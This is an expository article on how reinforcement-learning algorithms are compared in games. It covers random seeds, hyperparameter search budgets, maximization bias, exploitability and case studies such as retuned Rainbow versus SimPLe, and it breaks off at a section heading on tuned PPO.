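# Reproducibility of reinforcement-learning comparisons in games: search budgets, fixed opponents and payoff estimates

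## How learning algorithms are compared in games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that reflects how well it did, and changes its behaviour to collect more of this reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning stores the behaviour in a neural network. Games suit the method because their rules supply the reward, and several of its best-known successes have been in games. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) lists superhuman play on Atari video games, mastery of Go and wins over top poker professionals. Researchers who propose a new learning algorithm usually include a table in which it beats some older ones, called baselines. Producing that table takes many decisions, and each can introduce an error that isn't visible in the finished table.

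Training produces a policy, or agent, which is a rule that gives the probability of each available move in each game situation. Hyperparameters are the settings that a person chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update shifts the network) or the entropy coefficient (how strongly training rewards the agent for keeping its moves varied). A configuration is one complete set of hyperparameters. A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, including the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent to train against, and it usually trains by self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as interaction with copies or past versions of oneself.

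### An algorithm is not a single player

Running the same algorithm with the same configuration but a new seed produces a different policy, sometimes a much worse one. In an analogy from animal research, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one rat in a maze, an algorithm with all its hyperparameters fixed to a subspecies of rat, and an algorithm with some of them still open to the whole species. One rat's trip through the maze is not enough to judge a species. Similarly, "algorithm A beats algorithm B" is a claim about two distributions over policies, and a single match between trained agents uses only one sample from each.

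These distributions can be skewed. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each possible move, 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley. A typical agent ended with a return (total reward) near −450, but some reached about −250, so the average of roughly −425 was slightly better than the typical run. On PuddleWorld, another toy problem, about one DQN run in twenty failed badly. A sample of ten runs therefore has about a 60% chance of containing no failures (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), which would lead a researcher to overestimate the average and underestimate the spread. It took about 30 runs to estimate the average reliably on PuddleWorld.

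### From configurations to a chosen policy

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a new algorithm A beats an established algorithm B at a two-player card game. The researcher first has to set the search budget, which is how many configurations each algorithm gets and how many runs and training steps go into each configuration. Suppose A gets 20 configurations, while B runs once with the default settings of a public code library. Those defaults probably come from work on other problems. Any gap between A and B may then reflect unequal tuning, which can reverse a ranking.

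The researcher then trains each of A's configurations with three seeds, for 60 runs in all. Seed variation affects each configuration's average, which comes from three runs whose scores may be distributed like DQN's.

Next comes selection, and the researcher keeps the configuration with the best average. If all 20 were in truth equally good, one would still come out on top because its seeds were lucky, and its average would overstate what it can do. Statisticians call this maximization bias. Write $G$ for a run's performance, $h$ for a configuration and $\bar{G}_h$ for the average over the runs of $h$. Then

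$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar{G}_h\right] \;\geq\; \max_h \mathbb{E}[G \mid h].$$

When a researcher tries several configurations of an algorithm and reports the highest score, that score tends to exceed the true performance of the best configuration. Trying more configurations tends to widen the gap, so the researcher can raise the reported score by searching longer without changing the algorithm.

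Researchers usually retrain the winning configuration with fresh seeds and report only those runs, because scores on the tuning seeds can be misleading. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) found that scores on the tuning seeds and on separate test seeds differed significantly in many cases, across all the tuning methods. Patterson and colleagues recommend this two-stage procedure but caution that, although fresh seeds give an unbiased estimate for the chosen configuration, noise in the search may have led the researcher to choose the wrong one. A narrow interval from 100 fresh runs does not reflect that uncertainty.

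### Playing against something

The researcher now holds a handful of trained policies for each algorithm and needs to score them. An Atari game has a score of its own. To compare scores across games, researchers rescale them so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, a convention that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also follow:

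$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}.$$

In a multiplayer card game, an agent's result depends on its opponents. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can assess a strategy's quality apart from the other players' strategies. Researchers can simplify the comparison by using a fixed opponent, which they freeze before the evaluation so that it cannot adapt to the agent under test. The ranking then depends on the chosen opponent, and a different choice may reverse the order of two agents.

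Game theory offers a way out, which is to ask how the policy fares against the worst opponent it could meet. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a software library of games and algorithms, give the standard definitions. Let $\pi$ be the policies of all players, $\pi_{-i}$ the policies of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i(\pi)$ player $i$'s average payoff. A best response $b_i$ is a policy that earns player $i$ the most while the others keep $\pi_{-i}$ unchanged. Player $i$'s gain from switching to it is

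$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i(b_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

At a Nash equilibrium every $\delta_i$ is zero, so no player gains by switching alone. NashConv adds up the gains, and exploitability, in a two-player zero-sum game, is half of that:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi), \qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{2} = \frac{u_1(b_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, b_2)}{2}.$$

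The last step works because the two players' payoffs under $\pi$ cancel, leaving the average winnings of a best-responding opponent who plays half the games in each seat.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If both players use the policy "always rock", they draw every game and their payoffs are 0. Either could switch to paper and win every time, so $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 1$, NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1, the highest value this game allows. If both players instead mix the three moves equally, every move averages 0 against the mixture, so neither gains by switching, and NashConv and exploitability are both 0. A policy that plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper, the best response, earns ½·1 + ¼·0 + ¼·(−1) = 0.25 against it. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) remark in *Reevaluating Policy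 Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that every deterministic policy is maximally exploitable in this game, since another move always beats it. An algorithm that can only produce deterministic policies therefore cannot do well in this game, however long it trains.

The worst case matters in two-player zero-sum games because, as Schmid explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), the equilibrium policy also secures the best guaranteed payoff, and a player who uses it in both seats cannot lose on average to any opponent. The policy may still fail to exploit weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the uniform mixture only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, though that opponent is easy to beat. The guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Researchers can still compute NashConv in those games, but a low value does not ensure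 that a player will avoid losing.

Some papers report exploitability and others NashConv, as *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) notes. The two measures differ by a factor of two, so a reader who confuses them may think one of two equally good algorithms is twice as good as the other. Computing either measure exactly requires a best response over the whole game, which is infeasible in very large games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is typical of current practice. It introduces an algorithm called VRPO and reports exact exploitability in mid-sized games, more than 15% below all baselines, but head-to-head results in large ones. The experimenters matched learning rates across methods and left algorithm-specific hyperparameters at library defaults, so the methods may not have been equally well tuned, even in the games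 where exploitability was exact. In large games, some researchers instead train an exploiter, an agent that learns to beat one frozen policy and so approximates a best response to it.

### Averaging and ranking

Where the researcher settles for head-to-head play, the results go into an empirical payoff matrix, a table of average results between every pair of policies or algorithms. Researchers estimate each entry by playing games. Here is an invented one, with the row player's average payoff in each cell:

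| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If algorithm A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the results form a cycle, called an intransitivity. Every row of the payoff table then averages 0, so the algorithms have no true order. Sampling error would still produce a ranking, because each entry is estimated from a limited number of games. More games reduce that error but not the variation between training seeds. A million games between one policy from A and one from B measure those two policies very precisely but provide almost no information about the algorithms that produced them.

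A single game can dominate an algorithm's mean score on Atari. Agarwal and colleagues mention two algorithms with normalized scores above 50 on *James Bond*, where 1 is human level. The median, by contrast, would not change if the scores on nearly half the games were zero. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60. The mean is 41.25 and the interquartile mean is 53. The interquartile mean varies less from one experiment to the next, but here it hides the fact that a quarter of the runs learned nothing. Patterson and colleagues therefore think it is most useful across collections of games and warn against using it when an algorithm's behavior includes rare catastrophic failures.

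Agarwal and colleagues report the average with a bootstrap interval. To compute it, they draw a new set of runs from the existing ones with replacement, recompute the statistic, repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval does not make scores comparable if papers measured different things. The CURL paper scored each run by a maximum over evaluations instead of by performance at the end of training, and rated CURL above an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

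### What Henderson et al. found, and what came after

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* by Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made random seeds a standard concern. The team worked with simulated robots rather than games, training four widely used algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where jointed bodies learn to run, hop or swim. They used five seeds for each evaluation and mostly kept default settings while changing one thing at a time.

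Small changes had large effects on average return. Enlarging PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 cut its average return on the hopping task from 2,790 to 61. Three public implementations of TRPO, run with the same hyperparameters on the running task HalfCheetah, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205. The ranking of the four algorithms also changed with the task, with DDPG averaging the highest return on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the hopping task.

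Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with one configuration, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which weighs the gap between two averages against the spread within each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means that chance would produce a gap at least this large less than twice in a thousand tries, even though the groups differed only by chance. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, some far more lopsided than others, so the experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. The result is still a concern because, as Henderson and colleagues noted, some researchers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best few.

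In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) worked out how the number of seeds affects the probability of a wrong conclusion when comparing two algorithms. Three to ten runs were still the norm in 2021, when Agarwal and colleagues reported running five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. They found that median scores needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to stabilize and that one published ordering was probably backwards. In 2023, Patterson and colleagues judged five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and 30 sometimes too few.

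*GzDRL* (2026) reports that five runs with the same seed, on a hovering task in the robot simulator Gazebo, produced identical policies that all scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7%. Publishing the seed lets others reproduce the 18.43 exactly, but they need to know the spread across seeds before comparing the algorithm with another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly asks for a traceable experiment with measured variance and does not require bit-identical runs.

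## What a small random hyperparameter search can and cannot show

The spread across seeds shows how much one configuration's results vary, but not whether that configuration was a good choice. Most researchers choose it by a search. Random search is the easiest kind to analyse because its trials are independent, so basic probability is enough to work out how much ten or fifty of them can show.

### Drawing configurations at random

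The researcher first chooses which hyperparameters to tune and a range for each, such as 0.00001 to 0.01 for the learning rate and 0 to 0.1 for the entropy coefficient. The researcher then sets a rule for drawing values from each range and a budget of $k$ trials. In each trial, a program draws one value for every hyperparameter, trains the algorithm with that configuration and records a score from one seed or averaged over several. After $k$ trials, the researcher keeps the configuration with the highest score.

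The common alternative is grid search, which tries every combination of a few hand-picked values. The number of runs multiplies with each added hyperparameter. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu point out in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that seven hyperparameters with three values each need 2,187 runs. A grid also wastes trials when only one hyperparameter matters much. If that hyperparameter is the learning rate, nine trials on a three-by-three grid test only three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. Eimer and colleagues found that one or two hyperparameters dominated on each task they studied, though which ones varied between tasks. Almost none were safe to ignore, since the worst value of a hyperparameter scored within one standard deviation of the best value in only 7 of 126 cases.

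Call the best fraction $p$ of all configurations in the search space "good". One random trial misses the good ones with probability $1-p$. The trials are independent, so all $k$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

$$P(\text{at least one of } k \text{ trials is good}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A random search has a 40% chance of finding at least one of the top 5% of configurations in 10 trials, a 92% chance in 50 trials and a 95% chance in 59 trials. A 95% chance of finding one of the top 1% takes 299 trials.

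The formula does not depend on the number of hyperparameters, so fifty-nine trials reach the top 5% equally often whether the researcher tunes two or eleven. But "the top 5%" means the top 5% of whatever the chosen ranges and drawing rule produce. If the good region lies outside the range, no number of trials will find it. If it lies inside, the drawing rule affects how often a search finds it. Suppose an algorithm learns well only with a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0003, and the range runs from 0.00001 to 0.01. If the program draws uniformly from the range, about 2% of draws land in the good region, and ten trials find it 18% of the time. If it draws uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so that every factor of ten gets an equal share, 16% of draws land there and ten trials find it 82% of the time. Two papers could therefore both report "random search, ten trials" and have run very different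 searches.

### The expected best of k trials

The formula gives the chance of a hit, but comparing algorithms requires scores. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers report the expected best score from $k$ trials, as a curve over $k$. Their experiments are in language processing, but the calculation does not depend on the field.

Let $V$ be the score of one randomly drawn configuration and $V^*_k$ the best of $k$ such scores. The best score is at most $v$ only if all $k$ scores are, so $P(V^*_k \le v) = P(V \le v)^k$. The probability that the best score equals $v$ exactly is the difference between two such terms, which gives

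$$\mathbb{E}[V^*_k] = \sum_v v\,\Big(P(V \le v)^k - P(V < v)^k\Big).$$

Nobody knows the distribution of $V$, but a finished search of $B$ trials supplies an estimate of it. With the observed scores in order from the lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to the highest, $v_{(B)}$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V^*_k] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\tfrac{i}{B}\right)^k - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{B}\right)^k\right].$$

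One search of 50 trials therefore gives the whole curve from 1 to 50 without further training. Take five trials that scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. At $k=1$ the estimate is their mean, 0.5. At $k=2$ it is 0.64, and at $k=5$ it is 0.79, which is less than the 0.9 that the search reached. The calculation redraws from the five observed scores with replacement, and five redraws can miss the 0.9. The best score in a real search of five trials equals the expected best of five on average, so the estimate is biased low, most of all at the right-hand end of the curve. A researcher who wants to compare algorithms at 20 trials would therefore do better to run more than 20.

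Two algorithms' curves of expected best score against the number of configurations tried, $k$, can cross. In an invented example, algorithm A scores 0.7 with every configuration, while B scores 0.9 with 5% of its configurations and 0.4 with the rest. A's expected best score is 0.7 for every $k$, and B's is $0.4 + 0.5\,(1 - 0.95^k)$.

| Trials per algorithm | Chance that B finds a good configuration | Expected best of B | Expected best of A |
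|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.425 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.513 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.601 | 0.700 |
| 17 | 58% | 0.691 | 0.700 |
| 18 | 60% | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.862 | 0.700 |

B's expected best result passes A's at 18 trials. A paper that gave each algorithm 10 trials would probably report that A is better, and one that gave each 50 would probably report the opposite, even if neither made a mistake. Near this point, a single search can also rank the algorithms differently from the average. With 14 to 17 trials, B wins more than half of all searches, although its expected best result is still lower. With 18 trials, the search still misses B's good configurations 40% of the time, and B then appears 0.3 worse than A.

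Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing in practice. They ran 50 random trials each for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 trials, and the neural network did above that. Whether to measure the budget in trials or in time is also debatable. One trial of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card and one trial of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so logistic regression gets 25 times as many trials in the same time.

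They also worked out which conclusions hold when budgets are unequal. If an algorithm with a small budget beats one with a large budget, giving the first more trials would not reverse the result. If the algorithm with the large budget wins, the reason may be the algorithm or the budget, and the experiment can't show which. Equal numbers of trials help but do not make a comparison fair on their own, because researchers have had years to learn sensible hyperparameter ranges for popular algorithms but not for new ones.

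Readers can apply these rules only if papers describe the hyperparameter search. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. While 74% gave at least some of the winning hyperparameters, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

So far we have treated every score as exact. Real scores vary with the random seed, so the search is subject to maximization bias, which is easy to calculate in a simple case.

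Suppose a search tries 50 configurations that are all equally good, with a true score of 0.50. The standard deviation from run to run is 0.10, and each configuration gets three seeds. The average of three runs then has a standard deviation of $0.10/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.058$. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is about $2.25 \times 0.058 \approx 0.13$ too high. On average, it scores about 0.63 in the search and 0.50 on fresh seeds.

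The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations, from 0.09 with 10 to 0.14 with 100. Adding seeds reduces it faster. With 50 configurations, going from three seeds each to ten lowers the bias from 0.13 to 0.07. Unequal searches can therefore distort a comparison. If a new algorithm gets 50 configurations and an equally good baseline gets 5, with three seeds per configuration, the new one appears ahead by about 0.06 on the tuning seeds. If the baseline runs only in its default configuration, the false lead is 0.13.

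Fresh seeds remove the false lead, but there can still be a large risk that the search picked the wrong configuration. Suppose one of the 50 configurations is truly 0.05 better than the others. With three seeds per configuration, the search picks it only about one time in ten. With 30 seeds per configuration, the search picks it about two times in three but takes 1,500 training runs instead of 150, so the division of runs between configurations and seeds also has to be planned.

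Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of noise puts real algorithms in the wrong order. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, they ran every configuration of four algorithms 250 times on six small single-agent tasks and treated the results as the truth. They then drew small samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 papers, each with only a few seeds per configuration, and counted the papers that ranked the four algorithms incorrectly on a task.

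| Task | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 30 seeds | 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

A single swapped pair counts as an error here, so the figures overstate how often a paper would name the wrong winner. Still, a 22% error rate on Acrobot with 30 seeds is high for such a small task, and few papers use 30 seeds while tuning.

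A more sophisticated search can overfit to its tuning seeds more than random search does. Eimer and colleagues compared random search with DEHB, an evolutionary method that drops weak configurations after short training runs, and PB2, which trains a population of agents in parallel and adjusts their hyperparameters along the way. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs. On the Acrobot task, where lower scores are better, DEHB tuned on one seed found a configuration that scored 71 in tuning and 341 on fresh seeds. Random search found one that scored 78 in tuning and 137 on fresh seeds. With three tuning seeds, random search scored 88 in tuning and 99 on fresh seeds, while DEHB scored 76 and 381.

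These numbers are noisy, with standard deviations as high as 183, and the order of the methods changed on a second task, Pendulum. Adding tuning seeds helped up to three, but beyond that, results on fresh seeds generally got worse, perhaps because averaging over many seeds made the search harder within such a small budget. A paper that reports its own algorithm's score on the tuning seeds but the baselines' scores on fresh seeds gives its algorithm an unfair advantage.

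### How many trials were enough in 160,000 training runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from toy tasks. Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets in a much larger study that appeared in September 2026, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. The training took nearly a million hours of graphics-card time. Half of the datasets came from Atari games and half from continuous control, mostly simulated robots, where actions are quantities such as the force on a joint.

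The study covers single-agent tasks in offline learning, where an algorithm trains only on a fixed record of earlier behaviour. In self-play the opponent changes during training, which may make scores harder to compare, so the trial counts below are at best a rough guide for two-player games. The nearest counterpart for those games is the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, with about 7,000 training runs of tuned policy-gradient methods.

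Omi and colleagues planned 200 trials for each pair of algorithm and dataset, and asked how few trials would have led to the same conclusions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of algorithms the same way, 0 when they agree on half of the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other. In continuous control, most of the gain in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking came close to its final form within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising throughout the search.

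The plateau at 25 to 50 trials roughly fits the random-search formula, which gives a 72% chance of finding a configuration in the top 5% with 25 trials and a 92% chance with 50. The match is loose because the study combined random search with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a guided method that favours regions where earlier trials did well. It also makes sense that the ranking settled more slowly, since the strongest algorithms often scored close together and a small late improvement in one could swap two places. Agreement is necessarily perfect at 200 trials because the study used its own ranking at that point as the reference. A search of 1,000 trials might have changed the ranking again.

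Omi and colleagues used the same data to compare the spread of scores across configurations with the spread across seeds, both relative to the average score, for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of pairs, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. They conclude that extra seeds cannot make up for a search that covered too little.

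That conclusion is sound for a small search, but the 92% depends on the design. The search ranges were wide, with learning rates differing by a factor of up to 1,000, and included many configurations that an experienced researcher would never try. Each trial trained one policy, so the spread across configurations includes some seed noise. The spread across seeds came from five runs of one strong configuration, and Eimer and colleagues had found that good configurations tend to vary less between seeds. Within the best quarter of configurations, the two spreads were about equal. Two well-tuned algorithms would both fall in that quarter, so in such comparisons seeds deserve as much attention as hyperparameters.

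The study scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of trials, so that the score would not rest on one lucky trial. In continuous control, a check with fresh seeds gave nearly the same ranking. The rank correlation was τ = 0.94 for the interquartile mean and 0.83 for the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from the performance of the policy that recorded the data.

The study also measured how much leaving baselines at their default settings lowers their scores. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average score in the recorded data, six algorithms with the defaults of a public code library reached an interquartile mean of 0.47 across 25 environments, and 0.93 after full tuning. A paper that tunes its own algorithm but leaves the baselines at their defaults could therefore double the apparent quality of its method. Tuning also moved the algorithm IQL ahead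 of BCQ, which had led when both ran with their authors' recommended or closest available settings.

Omi and colleagues recovered part of the loss without running any trials on the new task. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from other environments and took the median of each numerical hyperparameter and the most common value of each categorical one. This single configuration reached 0.70 on environments not used to choose it, roughly half of the gain from full tuning. It works as a starting point for a baseline when there is no budget for a search.

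They also checked whether their search ranges were too narrow, in which case the best trials would cluster near the edges. For the median algorithm, the best tenth of trials fell near an edge only 0.1 percentage points more often than all its trials did, though for CQL the difference was 4.8 points. Any researcher with a finished search can run this check without running more trials.

Even after a thorough hyperparameter search, the choice of benchmark can change which algorithm comes first. When Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summary measures in about 25% of the groups. With groups of 20, this fell to about 15%.

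### One configuration for every game

Researchers usually tune each algorithm separately for each game, which shows how well it can perform when tuned for that game. Patterson and colleagues built their cross-environment benchmark to measure how well an algorithm performs with one configuration for all games. The researcher runs every configuration on every task with a few seeds, puts the scores on a common scale, picks the configuration with the highest average across tasks, and reruns it many times on each task.

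The common scale replaces each score with the fraction of runs on that task, across all algorithms and configurations, that did worse. This stops a task with large raw scores from dominating the average, but adding a weak algorithm to the comparison changes every algorithm's scaled scores.

With three seeds per configuration on the six small tasks, all 10,000 simulated papers found the correct overall order of the four algorithms. This took about 1,762 hours of processor time. Tuning separately on each task with ten seeds took about 2,208 hours and, as the table above shows, still got the order on Acrobot wrong in 31% of simulated papers. Pooling the tasks saves time because three seeds on each of six tasks give 18 runs per configuration. However, the two procedures estimate different things. With so few tuning seeds, the pooled benchmark does not support reliable conclusions about individual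 tasks, so it is better suited to claims about generality.

Using one configuration across tasks also reveals weaknesses that tuning for each task hides. DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different loss function, looked reliable when the researchers tuned it for each task, but with one configuration for all six tasks it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

Atari researchers have often tuned on a few games and applied the result to all of them, following a suggestion to tune on five of the 57. When Patterson and colleagues simulated this by tuning on two of their six tasks, the ranking became very unstable, even with 100 runs per configuration. More seeds do not help, because the error comes from which tasks the researcher picked.

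Patterson and colleagues then applied the benchmark to an open dispute about DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. Some researchers had added time-correlated noise to its actions, and others had used simpler independent noise. The comparison covered 28 simulated control tasks and used 36 configurations, three tuning seeds per task and 30 fresh seeds for the chosen configuration. Correlated noise did better on only 10 tasks, and the overall difference was negligible. Patterson and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons disagreed because of too few runs, default hyperparameters or a poor selection of tasks.

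### What a small search costs, and a protocol for running it

Grid searches often use more compute than a search of 50 trials with several seeds each. Eimer and colleagues tested search methods on three simulated robots and three games from Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated by a program. The baseline on Procgen was the algorithm IDAAC, which its original researchers had tuned with 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues gave the search methods 16 or 64 full runs, then tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds.

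DEHB matched or beat the baseline with both budgets. On Procgen its average rank was 1.7 against 2 for the baseline with 16 runs, and 1.0 against 1.3 with 64. Random search did less well, and a larger budget did not help it. As the budget grew from 16 to 64 runs, its average rank worsened from 2.3 to 3.3 on the simulated robots and from 2.7 to 3 on Procgen. Part of that may reflect improvement in the competing methods, but on the robots Eimer and colleagues saw random search overfit its tuning seeds. By the formula, 64 trials reach the top 5% far more often than 16 do (96% against 56%), but they also create more chances for a mediocre configuration to rank first by luck. With three tuning repetitions and three games per benchmark, the ranks support the modest claim that a small automated search can match a much larger manual one.

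From these results Eimer and colleagues drew up a protocol:

1. Define separate training and test sets, covering environment variations and every source of random seeds.
2. Define a search space with all hyperparameters that probably affect training.
3. Choose a search method.
4. Fix its budget.
5. Choose the score to optimise, averaged over enough episodes to be reliable.
6. Run the search on the training set with several tuning seeds.
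7. Evaluate the winning configurations on the test set with separate seeds, and report those results.

Every algorithm in the comparison, including the baselines, goes through the same steps with the same budget. Anyone who reuses published hyperparameters should report where they came from and how they were tuned, and should retune the algorithm if either is unknown. If the budget is running time, the hardware must also be comparable. The protocol deals well with selection bias and unequal effort, but it cannot ensure that the search space contains the good configurations, which was the central issue in a well-known dispute about Atari.

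### How a retuned Rainbow overtook SimPLe

In 2019 many researchers wanted algorithms that learn from little experience, and the benchmark was 26 Atari games with 100,000 interactions each, about two hours of play. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) introduced SimPLe in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. SimPLe learns to predict a game's next screen, then trains its agent mostly inside this simulation, for about 15 million simulated steps. They compared it with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN that learns from stored past experience. SimPLe learned faster than what they called "a highly tuned Rainbow baseline" on almost all games, and on *Freeway* it needed less than a tenth of the experience.

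The paper's appendix describes tuning the Rainbow baseline with five agents per configuration, but only on one game, *Pong*. The best configuration in that search updated the network once every four interactions, which was also the standard setting.

Within months, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides questioned the result in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). They reasoned that stored experience works much like a perfect model of the situations an agent has already visited, so a learned simulation that starts from those situations should add little. To test this, they made Rainbow update its network after every interaction instead of every fourth, look 20 steps ahead instead of 3 when estimating the value of a move, and begin learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.

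This Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It did better on 17 of the 26 games. It also learned from 3.2 million replayed samples, about a fifth of the number SimPLe drew from its simulation. Van Hasselt and colleagues had not searched the hyperparameters exhaustively and expected further tuning to improve the agent.

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, traced the gap to the number of network updates per interaction with the game. Standard Rainbow performs a quarter of an update per interaction. SimPLe's agent takes 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, which would be about 31.5 updates per real interaction at Rainbow's usual rate. Kielak gave Rainbow eight and otherwise made only small changes. The two algorithms then won 13 games each, and Rainbow's median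 score relative to human play was more than ten percentage points higher than SimPLe's. On *Freeway*, where SimPLe's advantage had been most striking, the tuned baseline had scored 0.1 and SimPLe 16.7, while Kielak's Rainbow scored 25. Kielak's Rainbow finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

The original search had little chance of finding this configuration. Rainbow's existing hyperparameters did not allow more than one update per interaction, so Kielak had to add one that did. Tuning on one game can't fully explain the baseline's low scores, since the tuned baseline did poorly even on *Pong*. After 100,000 interactions it scored −19.5, barely above random play at −20.4, while Kielak's version scored 1.3. More trials from the same ranges would not have closed that gap.

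The retuned results also have weaknesses. Kielak chose eight updates because that number gave the best results, and does not describe using separate games or seeds to make the choice, so some selection bias is likely. Both replies compared new Rainbow runs with SimPLe's published scores, and neither ran a new hyperparameter search for SimPLe. They show that SimPLe's original margin over Rainbow came largely from the baseline's settings, but not that replaying experience is always the better method. Van Hasselt and colleagues themselves expected learned models to help in other roles, such as planning ahead from the current situation.

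*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) describes both retuned versions as comparable to or better than SimPLe, with far less computation. The version by van Hasselt and colleagues became a standard baseline called Data-Efficient Rainbow, which appears as DER in the CURL comparison.

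## A 7,000-run test of tuned policy-gradient methods

The Rainbow dispute concerned one baseline on one benchmark. A similar doubt applies to about a decade of comparisons in games with hidden information, such as poker, in which the general-purpose algorithm PPO typically appeared as a baseline and lost. Rudolph and colleagues, whose study appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, suspected that earlier experimenters had tuned PPO badly. They tested this with 7,000 training runs, which took 345,000 processor hours, or about 49 hours per run.

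### Why self-play had a bad reputation

PPO is a policy-gradient method. It plays games with its current policy, raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once.

If a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock slightly too often, training it against itself makes paper more common, then scissors, then rock again. The policy circles the even mixture without settling on it, and if training stops at a bad moment, the final policy nearly always plays one move. Rudolph and colleagues accept that plain policy-gradient learning generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in such games.

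Researchers therefore built deep-learning versions of three older algorithms that provably approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games:

- Fictitious play computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies in each round, then adds it to the average.
- Double oracle keeps a pool of strategies, finds the equilibrium mixture of that pool, and adds a best response to the mixture.
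- Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) estimates how much better each move would have done in each situation, and shifts play toward the moves it regrets not making.

Neural networks make fictitious play, double oracle and CFR harder to run. The first two have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem in every round, and the most direct deep-learning version of CFR learns from very noisy estimates.

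### The case that PPO had been badly tuned

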